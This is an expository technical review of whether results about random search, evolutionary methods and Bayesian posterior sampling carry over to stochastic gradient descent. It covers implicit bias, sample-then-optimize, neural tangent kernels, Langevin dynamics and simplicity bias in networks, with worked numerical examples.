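# What results about random search, evolution and Bayesian learners tell us about stochastic gradient descent

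## The learners compared and what it means for a result to carry over

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains almost every neural network in use. It changes a network's numerical weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on a few examples. It is hard to analyse why the trained network so often works on new examples too, so much of learning theory concerns simpler procedures: drawing weights at random until they fit the data, mutating weights and keeping the improvements, or sampling weights from a Bayesian probability distribution. Researchers often then apply the conclusions to SGD, where some hold and others are plainly false.

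### Weights, loss and interpolation

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute one function from inputs (such as the pixels of a photograph) to outputs (such as scores for "cat" and "dog"). The parameter-function map takes each weight setting to the function it produces. Many settings produce the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged.

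The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and its values over all weight settings form the loss landscape. Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on new examples from the same source, and a network with low test error generalises well.

An interpolating solution is a weight setting that fits every training example. A network with more weights than examples usually has a great many. The smallest case is a function a·x₁ + b·x₂ with two weights, a and b, and one training example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Every pair with a + b = 2 fits, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−50, 52). On the new input (1, 0), the prediction is a, which could be any number, so it depends on which solution the learner finds.

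Real networks have this freedom on a large scale. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) described image networks trained with SGD on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with all the labels replaced by random ones. The networks fitted the training set perfectly and had a test error of 90%, the same as random guessing. A network with that much capacity could also fit the correct labels on its training images and still do no better than guessing on new ones, but with real labels SGD tends to find a solution that does better. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, describes such a preference either as a prior over functions, mostly implicit in the network's design, or as a regularising effect of the optimizer. "Implicit bias" usually refers to the second, a training method's preference among solutions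 that fit the data equally well.

### Six learners

- SGD: draw starting weights at random. Take a few training examples, compute the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and subtract a small multiple of it. Repeat with other examples. In symbols, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Plain gradient descent uses all the examples at every step.
- Guess and check: fix a distribution over weights. Draw a complete weight setting from it. If the setting fits all the training data, return it; if not, discard it and draw again.
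- Accept-if-better hill climbing: start from some weight setting and add a little random noise to every weight. Keep the change if the loss has not risen, otherwise undo it. Repeat.
- Genetic algorithm: score a whole population of weight settings and make the best few the parents. Fill the next generation with noisy copies of parents picked at random, plus one unaltered copy of the best individual. Some versions also combine the weights of several parents (crossover).
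- Evolution strategies (ES): keep a single weight setting. Make a number of copies with different random noise, score them, and move the original towards the noise that scored above average and away from the noise that scored below. Repeat from the new position.
- Bayesian learner: before any data arrive, assign a probability to every weight setting (the prior). Multiply each probability by how well the setting fits the data and rescale so that the total is one (the posterior). Draw one setting from the posterior. A fuller version averages the predictions of all settings instead.

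Only SGD computes slopes, but some of the other learners approximately follow them. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that hill climbing with very small mutations behaves like gradient descent with added noise. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, class ES as a gradient method because its score-weighted average of noise approximates the slope. They call only the genetic algorithm "gradient-free", and they used it to evolve Atari-playing networks with over four million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, later used ES to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, with only 30 noisy copies per step.

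SGD, hill climbing, the genetic algorithm and ES all build on earlier attempts. Guess and check starts afresh each time, which makes it easy to analyse but very slow.

### Why guess and check is a draw from a posterior

Let p be the probability that a single draw from the prior fits the data. Let A be any set of weight settings, such as those with test error below 5%, and let q be the probability that a single draw both fits the data and belongs to A. Guess and check returns a member of A on try t if the first t − 1 draws fail to fit the data and the next one fits and belongs to A, which has probability (1 − p)^(t−1) · q. Summing over all t gives q/p, the probability that guess and check returns a member of A. This is also the probability that a draw from the prior belongs to A given that it fits the data, which is the posterior probability of A under an all-or-nothing test of fit. Buzaglo,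 Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, accordingly treat guess and check as rejection sampling, a textbook way of drawing from a conditional distribution.

When outputs are continuous, the test of fit must allow some error. The line a + b = 2 has no area in the plane, so random guesses never hit it exactly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) therefore accepts any draw whose training loss falls below a threshold, and *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) allows every training output a small error τ.

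The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability that the prior gives it, so p is the volume of the interpolating solutions. If the prior is uniform over a bounded box, p is the fraction of the box that these solutions fill. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) estimates p by counting. If N of M guesses have zero training error, p is about N/M. A prior that is uniform over weights need not be uniform over functions, because a function that many weight settings produce gets the combined probability of all of them. The volume hypothesis builds on this unevenness and conjectures that solutions which generalise well fill most of the interpolating volume.

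### Easy to analyse, hopeless to run

The distribution of what guess and check returns has a simple formula. It is the prior restricted to the settings that pass the test. SGD has no such formula outside special cases, because its endpoint depends on the starting weights, the step size, the order of the examples and the landscape along the way. For this reason, Madhow and Wang study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. It picks among interpolating weights without regard to simplicity, so if the weights it picks generalise, the optimizer cannot be the cause.

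Proofs about guess and check are also short. Suppose a single draw has probability s of computing exactly the true function. Guess and check then stops after at most about 1/s tries on average, and it draws its candidates independently of the data. Buzaglo and colleagues can therefore treat it, roughly, as choosing from a list of 1/s functions fixed in advance, which standard learning theory already covers.

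Random search can become impractical as the training set grows. A function whose outputs are coin tosses matches n binary labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 1,024 for 10 examples and about one in four billion for 32. For 300 examples, the expected number of guesses exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Random networks can match the labels more or less often than coin tosses would. Peleg and Hein point out that they can lean towards giving every input the same answer, which hurts on small training sets. But a simple target function may have a high prior probability, in which case random search finds it much sooner.

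The compute required has still kept experiments very small. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein's experiments used at most 32 training examples. To reach 600, Pakman and colleagues estimated the volumes with a sampling method from statistical physics instead of guessing, in runs of up to several weeks.

SGD has no comparable trouble. In the random-label experiment, it fitted the whole CIFAR10 training set without changing the learning-rate schedule, and *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) reported that random labels increased training time by a small constant factor.

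*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports one striking exception to the rule that guessing fails. Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of language models after pretraining, the long first phase of gradient training on general text. They kept the 50 best noisy copies and had them vote on each answer. With equal training compute, this method mostly matched or beat ES and two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The comparison somewhat favors guessing, because the PPO and GRPO models answered each question once, without a vote. Even so, good solutions must be common near the pretrained weights, whereas Gan and Isola found almost none around an untrained network. The difference is in the prior, which here covers a small region around a point that gradient descent had already found.

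### Four things a result can be about

Some results concern only volume. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that if some narrow network could have produced the labels, the share of the interpolating volume with test error above a given level shrinks exponentially as examples are added. The result does not involve training, so it holds whichever optimizer one uses. But it does not establish which part of the volume that optimizer reaches. A method that generalises badly would have to favour the shrinking high-error part, and the paper leaves open when practical methods do so.

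Other results concern the function the learner ends up with, which determines its predictions on new inputs, its test error, and whether it is simple in some defined sense. Two learners can match on all of these and still have quite different weights.

Claims about the weights or the computation inside the network need stronger evidence. These include claims about sharpness (how strongly the loss curves around a solution) and about what an intermediate layer represents. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that ES and GRPO brought language models to similar task accuracy, but their changes to the weights were nearly at right angles and differed in size by orders of magnitude. Two networks with equal accuracy may also err on different inputs, so equal accuracy doesn't establish that they compute the same function and is weak evidence about how they work inside.

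The learners also differ in how much searching they need. Guess and check needs about 1/p draws, a number that depends only on the volume of the solutions. SGD moves step by step along a path, and a short path can lead to a solution of minute volume. This happens when SGD fits random labels, where solutions are so rare that guessing would never find one.

### When a result carries over

The safest case is a result that depends only on the loss landscape and holds for every weight setting, because it then covers whatever SGD returns. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, presents a bound of this type. Choose a distribution P over a countable set of functions before the data arrive. Networks with weights of finite precision qualify. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every function h in the set satisfies

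test error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

If P gives a network probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, n is 50,000 and δ is 1%, the last term is about 0.08. A network with no training errors then has a test error of at most about 8%, whether guessing, evolution or SGD produced it. P need not describe the learner, but the learner determines which h goes into the formula. If SGD tended to find functions with almost no probability under P, the bound would still hold but would be too loose to use.

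A statement about *most* interpolating solutions also requires SGD and the simpler learner to give nearly the same distribution over the property in question, though their weights may differ. If bad solutions have posterior probability δ, and SGD's chance of a bad solution differs from that by at most ε, then SGD finds a bad solution with probability at most δ + ε. A much cruder match can be enough when δ is tiny. If δ is one in a million and SGD is a thousand times likelier than the posterior to land on a bad solution, it still does so in only one run in a thousand.

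In the example with two weights, the match can be exact. Gradient descent on the squared error changes a and b by equal amounts at every step, so the difference a − b keeps its starting value. Guess and check, with independent normal priors of equal spread on a and b, also does not change the distribution of a − b, since the data constrain only the sum. If gradient descent starts from a draw from the same prior, the two learners give the same distribution of predictions on the input (1, 0), up to the tolerance in the test of fit. If it starts from zero, it always returns (1, 1), so the two distributions no longer match.

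Peleg and Hein give a result for guess and check that does not carry over to SGD. Their networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive constant makes the output scores grow or shrink together, so the highest score stays highest and no classification changes. The scale of the prior therefore has no effect on the test accuracy of guess and check, but the scale of the starting weights matters a great deal for SGD. Large starting weights produce large scores, so the loss is already close to zero once the training examples are classified correctly. The slopes of the loss then almost vanish, and training stalls with the decision boundary close to the examples.

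With 16 training images of handwritten zeros and sevens, and starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) had relied partly on the near-tie at the larger scale to argue that generalisation does not depend much on the optimizer.

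## When gradient descent samples from a Bayesian posterior

In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from a draw from the prior can end at an exact draw from the posterior. The earlier example with weights a and b, where gradient descent matched guess and check, is one case of this. The result only partly extends to deep networks. In a separate argument, the sampling comes from the noise of SGD, but this relies on assumptions about the noise that measurements in deep networks contradict.

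### One example and two weights

Suppose the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with independent standard normal priors on the two weights, and the only training example has input x = (2, 1) and target y = 5. Every weight setting on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits. The squared error ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)² has gradient (2w₁ + w₂ − 5) · (2, 1), so every step of gradient descent is a multiple of (2, 1). Gradient descent therefore never changes w₁ − 2w₂, which gives the position in the perpendicular direction (1, −2).

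Gradient descent started at zero therefore ends at (2, 1), the only multiple of (2, 1) on the line. This point is also the posterior mean. A standard normal prior has the same spread in every direction, so the training example carries no information about w₁ − 2w₂, whose mean stays at zero.

Now start from a random draw, say (1, −1). The prediction is 1, which is 4 too low. Gradient descent adds 0.8 · (2, 1) and ends at (2.6, −0.2). The value of w₁ − 2w₂ was 3 before training and is still 3. For any starting point w₀ the endpoint is

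w = w₀ + x · (y − w₀·x) / |x|²,

where |x|² = 5. If w₀ comes from the prior, the endpoints all lie on the line, and their positions along it have the same normal distribution that they had before training. That is the posterior, so each run gives one exact posterior draw.

The two starts differ in their predictions on new inputs. On (1, −2), the prediction is w₁ − 2w₂. Gradient descent from zero always predicts 0 there, while gradient descent from prior draws gives predictions with mean 0 and variance 1 + 4 = 5, the same as before training. On (1, 0), which overlaps with the training input, starting from prior draws gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.2, down from 1. So a Bayesian result about the average prediction applies to gradient descent from zero, but a result about how much posterior draws vary does not.

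Gradient descent still matches the posterior with more training examples, and so does SGD. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its own input, so the weights can only move in combinations of the training inputs. From a given start, they can reach only one perfect fit this way, so if SGD converges to a perfect fit, it must be that one. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so it can leave these directions and reach a different solution.

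Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani called this procedure "sample-then-optimize" at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. It also works when the labels are noisy, but ordinary training has to change because the posterior is no longer confined to the line of perfect fits, where plain gradient descent always ends. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) adds random noise to the targets and penalises the distance from the starting weights. It credits this method to Papandreou and Yuille (2010). *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives an equivalent formula that turns a prior draw into a posterior draw in one calculation.

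Suppose the label noise in the two-weight example has variance 5. The posterior mean shrinks to (1, 0.5), and the variance of the weights in the direction of (2, 1) is 0.5. We can sample from this posterior by drawing a noisy target y′ once, equal to 5 plus noise of variance 5, and minimising (y′ − w·x)²/10 + |w − w₀|²/2. The result has the right mean and variance. With the penalty but no added noise in the target, the variance would be only 0.25.

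Some researchers deliberately use SGD as a sampler. *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lin, Antorán and colleagues, 2023) applies it to Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The samples often gave accurate predictions well before SGD had converged.

### Very wide networks

A network with several layers is not linear in its weights, but a very wide one is nearly linear. At the start of training, the input to each unit is a sum of many small random terms, so by the central limit theorem the output of an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ before training. For the two-weight model, K(x, x′) is x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂.

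Training depends on a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′). It is the sum, over all weights, of the output's slope at x with respect to that weight times its slope at x′. It roughly measures how much a gradient step on x′ shifts the output at x. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and proved that, for infinitely wide networks, it does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training.

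Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that such a network behaves like a linear model throughout training, given squared error and a small enough learning rate. The gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows. Individual weights hardly move, but there are so many of them that the output still changes by a finite amount. After training, the output at a new input x* is

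f(x*) = f₀(x*) + Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their targets and f₀ for the untrained network. This is the endpoint formula of the two-weight model again, but with a complication. The starting function f₀ is random with kernel K, while the correction uses Θ. The formula yields posterior draws when the two kernels are proportional to each other.

If only the last layer is trained, the two kernels are equal and the trained network is an exact draw from the posterior, with the distribution of untrained networks as the prior. If all layers are trained, Θ includes extra terms from the earlier layers. The trained network is still a draw from a Gaussian process, but Lee and colleagues note that this process is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, with a possible exception for linear networks without biases, where the kernels are proportional.

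The two-weight model can reproduce the problem if we keep the standard normal prior but double the step size for w₁. The weights then move along (4, 1) and, starting from zero, end at about (2.22, 0.56). On the input (1, −2), predictions from random starts have mean 1.11 and variance 5.25, whereas the posterior has mean 0 and variance 5. Using a prior with variance 2 on w₁ would make the posterior mean match at 1.11, but the posterior variance would be 5.56. The mismatch remains because w₁ moves as if its prior variance were 2, while its starting values have a variance of only 1.

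He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the failure in wide networks to the same kind of shortfall. In the linear approximation, changing the weights in the earlier layers changes the output, but the output at initialization has no corresponding variance. They supply the missing variance by adding a random function to each network and keeping it fixed during training. With squared error and infinite width, the trained network is then an exact draw from the posterior for a prior with kernel Θ. They also prove that predictions vary at least as much across the corrected networks as across ordinary ones, and at least as much across ordinary networks as across those in which only the last layer is trained. The three variances in the small example, 5.56, 5.25 and 5, follow this order.

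Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs closely followed the theory for gradient descent. The exact Bayesian predictions were similar but visibly different. The Bayesian calculation may be good enough for a rough idea of what a trained network will predict, but it's less reliable for questions about uncertainty.

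He and colleagues found that the uncertainty could matter a lot on inputs unlike the training data. They combined test images of handwritten digits with images of letters, which the networks had never seen, and counted every answer on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, groups of ten corrected networks had an error rate over 15 percentage points lower than groups of ordinary ones. On the digits alone, the corrected groups were about 0.2 points worse. On a harder pair of image datasets, the two kinds of group showed no clear difference in how well confidence tracked error.

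All of this assumes that the tangent kernel stays fixed, so the network can't learn new internal features. Networks of practical size often do learn them. Lee and colleagues found that the linear model agreed well even with a wide residual network trained on the full CIFAR10 dataset, but they also report that the error grows with dataset size, and they expect some layers of modern networks to be far from the linear regime. They cite earlier experiments in which convolutional networks of finite width, without pooling, did better than their infinitely wide counterparts. A theory in which more width only brings a network closer to its infinite-width limit doesn't explain that advantage.

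### Noise as a sampler

So far the randomness has come entirely from the starting weights. The other way to get posterior draws is to take the randomness from noise during training, so that the draws don't depend on the starting weights.

Let C(w) be minus the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, so that the posterior density is proportional to e^(−C(w)). With squared error and a normal prior, C is the error on the data plus a penalty on large weights. Langevin dynamics repeats the step

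w ← w − h·C′(w) + √(2hT)·ξ,

where h is a small step size, ξ is a fresh standard normal number and T is the temperature. To see where this leads, imagine a large number of independent runs, and let p(w) be the density of runs at w. The slope carries runs downhill, which produces a flow of −C′(w)·p(w). The noise spreads them from crowded regions to emptier ones, which produces a flow of −T·p′(w). In a steady state the two cancel, so T·p′ = −C′·p, and the solution is

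p(w) ∝ e^(−C(w)/T).

At T = 1 this is the posterior. At lower temperatures the runs concentrate near the weights with the lowest loss, and at higher temperatures they spread out. The general form is called a tempered posterior. The same derivation works for a model with many weights if the noise is equally strong in all directions and everywhere in weight space.

Welling and Teh turned this into a practical method in 2011, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. They estimated the slope from a few examples at a time, as SGD does, and added artificial noise. The small batches also contribute noise, but its variance per step shrinks with the square of the step size, while the variance of the artificial noise shrinks in proportion to the step size. If the step size falls by a factor of 100, the variance of the batch noise falls by a factor of 10,000 and that of the artificial noise by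 only 100, so the batch noise soon becomes negligible. However, small steps make the method explore slowly. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated that if the step size stays constant instead, the samples near a minimum spread more widely than the posterior.

Ordinary SGD has only the batch noise, but one can still work out its temperature. Suppose the loss L is an average over N examples, and the slope for a single example has variance c around the overall slope. With batches of S examples and learning rate η, the noise in each step has variance η²c/S. Langevin dynamics with step size η would have 2ηT, and setting the two equal gives

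T = ηc / 2S.

The temperature therefore rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. The posterior depends on the total cost C = N·L, not the average L, so SGD matches it only when T = 1/N, or η = 2S/(cN). With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and c = 1, the required learning rate is 0.004. Mandt and colleagues derive the same formula for the best constant learning rate in a model with many weights, where c is the average noise variance per weight. In their experiments on small linear and logistic regressions, the spread of SGD's weights matched their prediction well.

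Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the temperature to explain why small batches often generalise better. Under Langevin dynamics, the chance that the weights are in a given basin is proportional to the basin's total posterior probability, so a broad basin can be more probable than a deeper but narrower one. There should be a best noise level, because with too little noise the weights stay in narrow basins and with too much they can't settle in deep ones. To keep the noise level fixed, the batch size should grow in proportion to the learning rate and the size of the training set.

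They tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 800 units. When trained on 1,000 images of digits, the network did best at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. The best batch size also rose in proportion to the size of the training set above about 20,000 images.

These results are good evidence that the ratio of learning rate to batch size controls the noise that matters, but much weaker evidence that SGD samples from a posterior, because other theories of the noise predict the same scaling. For example, *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) derives a linear scaling rule from a theory in which SGD generally does not sample from the posterior for its own loss.

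### Whether the noise meets the conditions

The temperature was derived for noise that is equal in all directions. Near a minimum, in a direction with curvature a and noise variance c, the weights under SGD have variance ηc/(2Sa), whereas the posterior variance is 1/(Na). One learning rate can match the two variances in every direction only if c is the same in all of them. If c is 1 in one direction and 100 in another, SGD with the best single learning rate has about 2% of the posterior variance in the first direction and about twice the posterior variance in the second.

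Mandt and colleagues show that SGD near a quadratic minimum samples from the exact posterior if one multiplies each step by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix, suitably scaled. This is hard to use in practice because the matrix has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. It also requires noise in every direction, since otherwise the matrix has no inverse.

Deep networks are far from this. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small image networks and found that the rank of its covariance matrix was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so nearly all directions had essentially no noise. If the loss is also flat in such a direction, the weights keep their starting values along it, as w₁ − 2w₂ did in the small example. The spread in that direction then comes from the initial draw, and further training won't correct it if the draw came from the wrong distribution.

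They also proved that, under their assumptions, the steady state of SGD has the form e^(−Φ/T) for some function Φ, but Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is the same in all directions. When the noise is uneven, SGD may spend most of its time at points that are not minima of the loss. The weights can also circulate. In an artificial example with two weights, they end up circling a saddle point, where the loss curves up in one direction and down in another.

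To look for circulation in a real network, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small one on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. They discarded the first 1,000 passes and kept the learning rate fixed after that. The weights' movements from one pass to the next were disproportionately slow, whereas random jitter around a minimum would have contained all frequencies equally. The weights' positions also stayed correlated over very long stretches, and the slope of the overall loss remained large, so this was not simple random motion near a minimum. It is less clear whether the weights moved in loops, because a slow drift along a valley could also produce low frequencies and long correlations.

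The noise would also have to stay constant as the weights move. Under squared error, it cannot stay constant all the way to a solution that fits every training example exactly, because the slope for each example is proportional to the error on that example. When every error is zero, every batch has zero slope, so SGD stops and has no noise for a temperature to describe. With the usual classification loss, the slopes shrink but do not quite reach zero. Chaudhari and Soatto found almost the same range of noise strengths at 20%, 40% and 100% of training. This supports the assumption of constant noise for their networks, though the directions of the noise could still have changed.

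*Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites a finding that the assumptions about the noise and the shape of the loss that lead to a normal steady state often failed for two larger networks, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, on CIFAR-100. This dataset contains small photographs in a hundred classes. The assumption that the noise is roughly normal may be the least problematic of these. In an untrained network, Smith and Le found that the slopes for one weight formed two separate peaks across single examples, but nearly a bell curve across batches of 30.

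### Whether training lasts long enough

Even with ideal noise, SGD takes time to reach a steady state. Within one basin this time may be manageable, but the time to cross from one basin to another typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. A barrier ten times the temperature multiplies the crossing time by about 22,000, and a barrier twenty times the temperature multiplies it by nearly 500 million. So SGD might sample accurately within the first basin it enters but still visit the basins with probabilities quite different from the posterior's. This matters for results about generalisation, which often depend on which basin a learner finds. Mandt and colleagues restrict their analysis to the neighbourhood of one minimum, and write that little can be said in general about the earlier search for it.

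Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tested the Langevin picture by tracking how far the weights travel. In free random motion, the distance grows with the square root of time. Their networks moved faster than this early in training and more slowly late on. Slower movement alone doesn't rule out Langevin dynamics, since the walls of a basin also hold back an ideal sampler. But in a basin the distance should eventually level off, whereas the power law they use to describe the late movement keeps growing. This suggests the weights had not reached a steady state, even after long runs. Their theory, which assumes large batches, still has a local steady state, which is a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions SGD can reach.

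Another complication is that the learning rate usually falls towards zero in practical training. The temperature falls with it, so the weights settle near a minimum instead of continuing to sample around it. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, a 2025 paper on a software package, accordingly treats gradient descent as the low-temperature limit of Langevin-type samplers. It puts the noise back and runs the samplers in parallel so that a group of separately trained networks converges to the posterior. Without that noise, the final basin depends on where the weights were as the temperature fell, because a run that cools before crossing the relevant barriers stays in its current basin.

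Even samplers built to draw from a Bayesian posterior are hard to check. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, discusses experiments in which "cold" posteriors, with a temperature below 1, predicted better than the supposedly exact one. The post leaves open whether the posterior or the sampler was at fault, since the sampler used Langevin steps without the usual correction for their finite size. If that doubt remains for a purpose-built sampler, good test accuracy can't establish that SGD samples from the posterior.

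More recent work still uses the approximation but is more careful about what the approximation covers. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that first memorise their training data and only much later generalise. It uses the posterior to determine which kind of basin is preferable, and treats when SGD gets there as a separate question about the optimizer. None of this settles how closely SGD and the posterior agree on the functions they produce, but experiments can measure that directly.

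## Simple functions in random networks and in trained ones

We need to know how the prior spreads its volume over functions before we can compare the functions that SGD and the posterior produce. In most common networks, the volume is spread very unevenly, and the functions with the most volume are simple. On small tasks, SGD and the posterior largely produce the same functions, although the best-known evidence for this is less informative than it seems.

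### A network small enough to count

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) traces the uneven volumes of functions to the parameter-function map, which links each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. We can work out the whole map by hand for a very small network.

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the two hidden units is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Under the prior, each of its six weights is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives 3⁶ = 729 equally likely settings. The input (0, 0) always produces 0, so only the outputs for the other three inputs can vary, which gives 2³ = 8 possible functions.

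| The output is 1 when | Settings (of 729) |
|---|---|
| never | 506 |
| at least one input is 1 | 49 |
| x₁ is 1 | 43 |
| x₂ is 1 | 43 |
| only x₁ is 1 | 41 |
| only x₂ is 1 | 41 |
| both inputs are 1 | 4 |
| exactly one input is 1 | 2 |

If neither output weight is positive, the output is always 0, whatever the four hidden weights are. This alone accounts for 324 settings. "Exactly one input is 1" requires a particular value for every weight, except that the two hidden units can be swapped. One hidden unit must compute x₁ − x₂, the other must compute x₂ − x₁, and both output weights must be 1. A function has a large volume when many of the weights can change without affecting it.

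Suppose the training data contain two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. Two functions fit these examples: "at least one", which 49 settings produce, and "exactly one", which 2 settings produce. Guess and check therefore returns "at least one" with probability 49/51, or about 96%. The data don't include (1, 1), the input on which the two functions differ, so this preference comes entirely from the prior. If the true rule is "exactly one", guess and check is wrong on that input about 96% of the time.

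A simple function can have a small volume. For example, "both inputs are 1" is about as easy to describe as "at least one input is 1", but it has less than a tenth of the volume.

### Why large volume goes with simplicity

There is a general reason why the reverse is rare, and functions with a large volume tend to be simple. Imagine a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable functions. An efficient code needs about log₂(1/p) bits for a function with probability p, so a function with volume 1/1,024 needs about 10 bits. Anyone who knows the network's design and the prior can reconstruct the code, so those 10 bits, together with a fixed description of the network, are enough to specify the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound of this kind,

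P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the volume of the function f, K(f) is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The bound would also hold if every function had the same volume, so it takes experiments or further proofs to show that networks are biased at all.

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven Boolean inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), which is about 1% for the most common one. If this pattern continues down to the rarest functions, which no sample could reach, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv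 complexity, a measure based on how many new patterns a compression program finds in the list of 128 outputs. Normal and uniform distributions of the weights gave similar results.

There is also a proof for the perceptron, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier result that, without a constant term in the sum, every possible number of 1s among the outputs is equally likely. With seven binary inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has volume 1/128. If coin tosses set the 128 outputs instead, that function would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

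### Which networks have the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that a network's simplicity bias depends on its components. They computed the output of untrained two-input networks at every point of a grid, which turns each function into a greyscale picture. They then measured how complex the pictures were, for example by how much of each consisted of high-frequency waves.

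ReLU networks nearly always produced smooth pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, and changing the network's width had no effect on it.

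The pattern was similar in GPT-2, an early language model. Teney and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for it and generated 100 tokens (pieces of text) from each. The standard design produced fairly repetitive sequences. ReLU units made them more repetitive, and tanh or sine units made them less so.

These differences affected trained networks too. In one task, a network had to tell whether the remainder of a sum divided by 10, 7 or 4 was in the lower half of its range. Smaller divisors make the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. A ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly in all three versions, but it generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other units learned all three versions once the experimenters scaled up their internal signals by the right amount. Simplicity bias is therefore a disadvantage when the target is complex.

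Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they report that it is practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. So gradient descent does not produce good generalisation in every architecture. They add that gradient descent can still reach complex functions in networks where those functions have little volume in parameter space, and that their results do not refute research on the implicit bias of SGD.

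### Weakening the bias

If simplicity bias explains why trained networks generalise, then weakening it should make them generalise worse. ReLU networks are unsuitable for this test because the size of their weights barely affects the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, instead used a ten-layer tanh network with seven Boolean inputs, and compared random weights at a scale of 1 with random weights at a scale of 8. With large random weights, such a network becomes chaotic, meaning small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

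Even at scale 8, the simplest functions had about 10²⁵ times the average volume, but complex functions still dominated the random draws because there are so many of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a volume of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The networks at scale 1 came close to this. If the volume falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total volume at each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so a complexity of 100 is 256 times as likely as a complexity of 20.

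Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, using a variant of SGD, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks at scale 8 made far more errors than those at scale 1 and typically learned functions more complex than the target. The function that networks at scale 1 learned most often was typically simpler than the target. Both kinds did poorly on very complex targets.

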